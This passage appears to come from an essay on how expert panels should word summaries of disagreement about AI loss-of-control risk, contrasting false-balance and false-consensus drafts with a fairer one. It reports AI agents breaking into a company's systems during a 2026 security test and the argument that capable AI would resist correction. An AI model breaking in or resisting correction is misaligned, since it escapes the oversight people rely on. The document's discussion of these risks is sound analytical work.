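A detailed argument supports the first view, while the second contradicts the historical record, since Turing raised the possibility in 1951. Giving each a sentence makes them look equally well founded. The passage also omits the views in between, which most of the field holds. By writing "Only time will tell", the panel avoids weighing anything and ignores the tests of control that researchers can run in the next few years.

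The second version commits wrongful exclusion:

> Experts agree that advanced AI could escape human control. Nobody has a reliable method for controlling highly autonomous systems, and in July 2026 AI agents broke into a company's computers during a security test. Governments should prepare for a loss of control.

The middle sentence is accurate, which makes the passage persuasive. But the first sentence turns a wide disagreement into a consensus through the words "agree" and "could", much as "all intelligence experts agree" did. Even someone who puts the chance of takeover at one in a thousand can accept that it could happen. The passage gives no sceptic's reasons and never mentions how large the risk is, though its advice depends on that. A panel could make the same mistake in the other direction by writing that AI systems remain tools under human control and that experts see no imminent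 threat.

A fair version is longer:

> Researchers disagree widely about how likely AI systems are to gain lasting control over human affairs against human wishes. Experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe run from about zero to 99%. In a survey answered in December 2024, the median AI researcher put the chance that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10%. About a quarter said 25% or more, and about half said less than 10%. The question set no deadline and covered more than takeover. Nobody yet has a reliable way to control highly autonomous systems. Researchers who consider the risk high argue that training does not fix the goals a system ends up with, and that a capable enough system would resist correction. Many who consider it low expect AI to spread slowly enough for people to find and repair failures, and say that known security methods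 would have prevented the July 2026 break-in at the company Hugging Face. Evidence that control methods keep working from one generation of models to the next would support the researchers who consider the risk low, and evidence that they fail would support those who consider it high, but neither would show whether a takeover will eventually happen.

The fair version doesn't call either side the majority, because the researchers in this survey split almost evenly around 10%. It gives shares and the full range instead of saying "most" and "some", so it includes the people at both extremes without letting them dominate. The note on the survey's question is there so readers know what the 10% covers. The break-in appears in the sceptics' half because it is the strongest recent evidence against them and they have answered it in print. The survey sentences give the figures without calling them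 high or low, because a worried reader might object to treating 5% as a low estimate when most people would find a 5% chance of extinction appalling.

The summary will have room for less, perhaps this:

> Half of the AI researchers surveyed in 2024 put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment by AI at 10% or more. Sceptics expect people to catch and fix failures of control in time, but nobody yet has a reliable method for controlling highly autonomous systems.

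The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) describes expert opinion on loss of control as varying widely. That wording avoids the false agreement of the second passage and acknowledges the sceptics' view, but on its own it leaves out their reasons, as the range in the 2025 edition did. Unlike "18 to 59 cm", it doesn't fix a number in readers' minds, and a panel that distrusts the surveys could reasonably prefer it. That panel could still add a sentence giving each side's reasons.

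The United Nations panel's executive summary is closer to the second passage, since it gives the finding on control without the sceptics' reply. The panel defines "balanced" as weighing data without undue optimism or pessimism, which describes its own attitude but doesn't show how far experts disagree. In the next edition, the panel could add one sentence after the finding on control: "Some researchers accept this but expect slow adoption and ordinary security measures to keep failures repairable."
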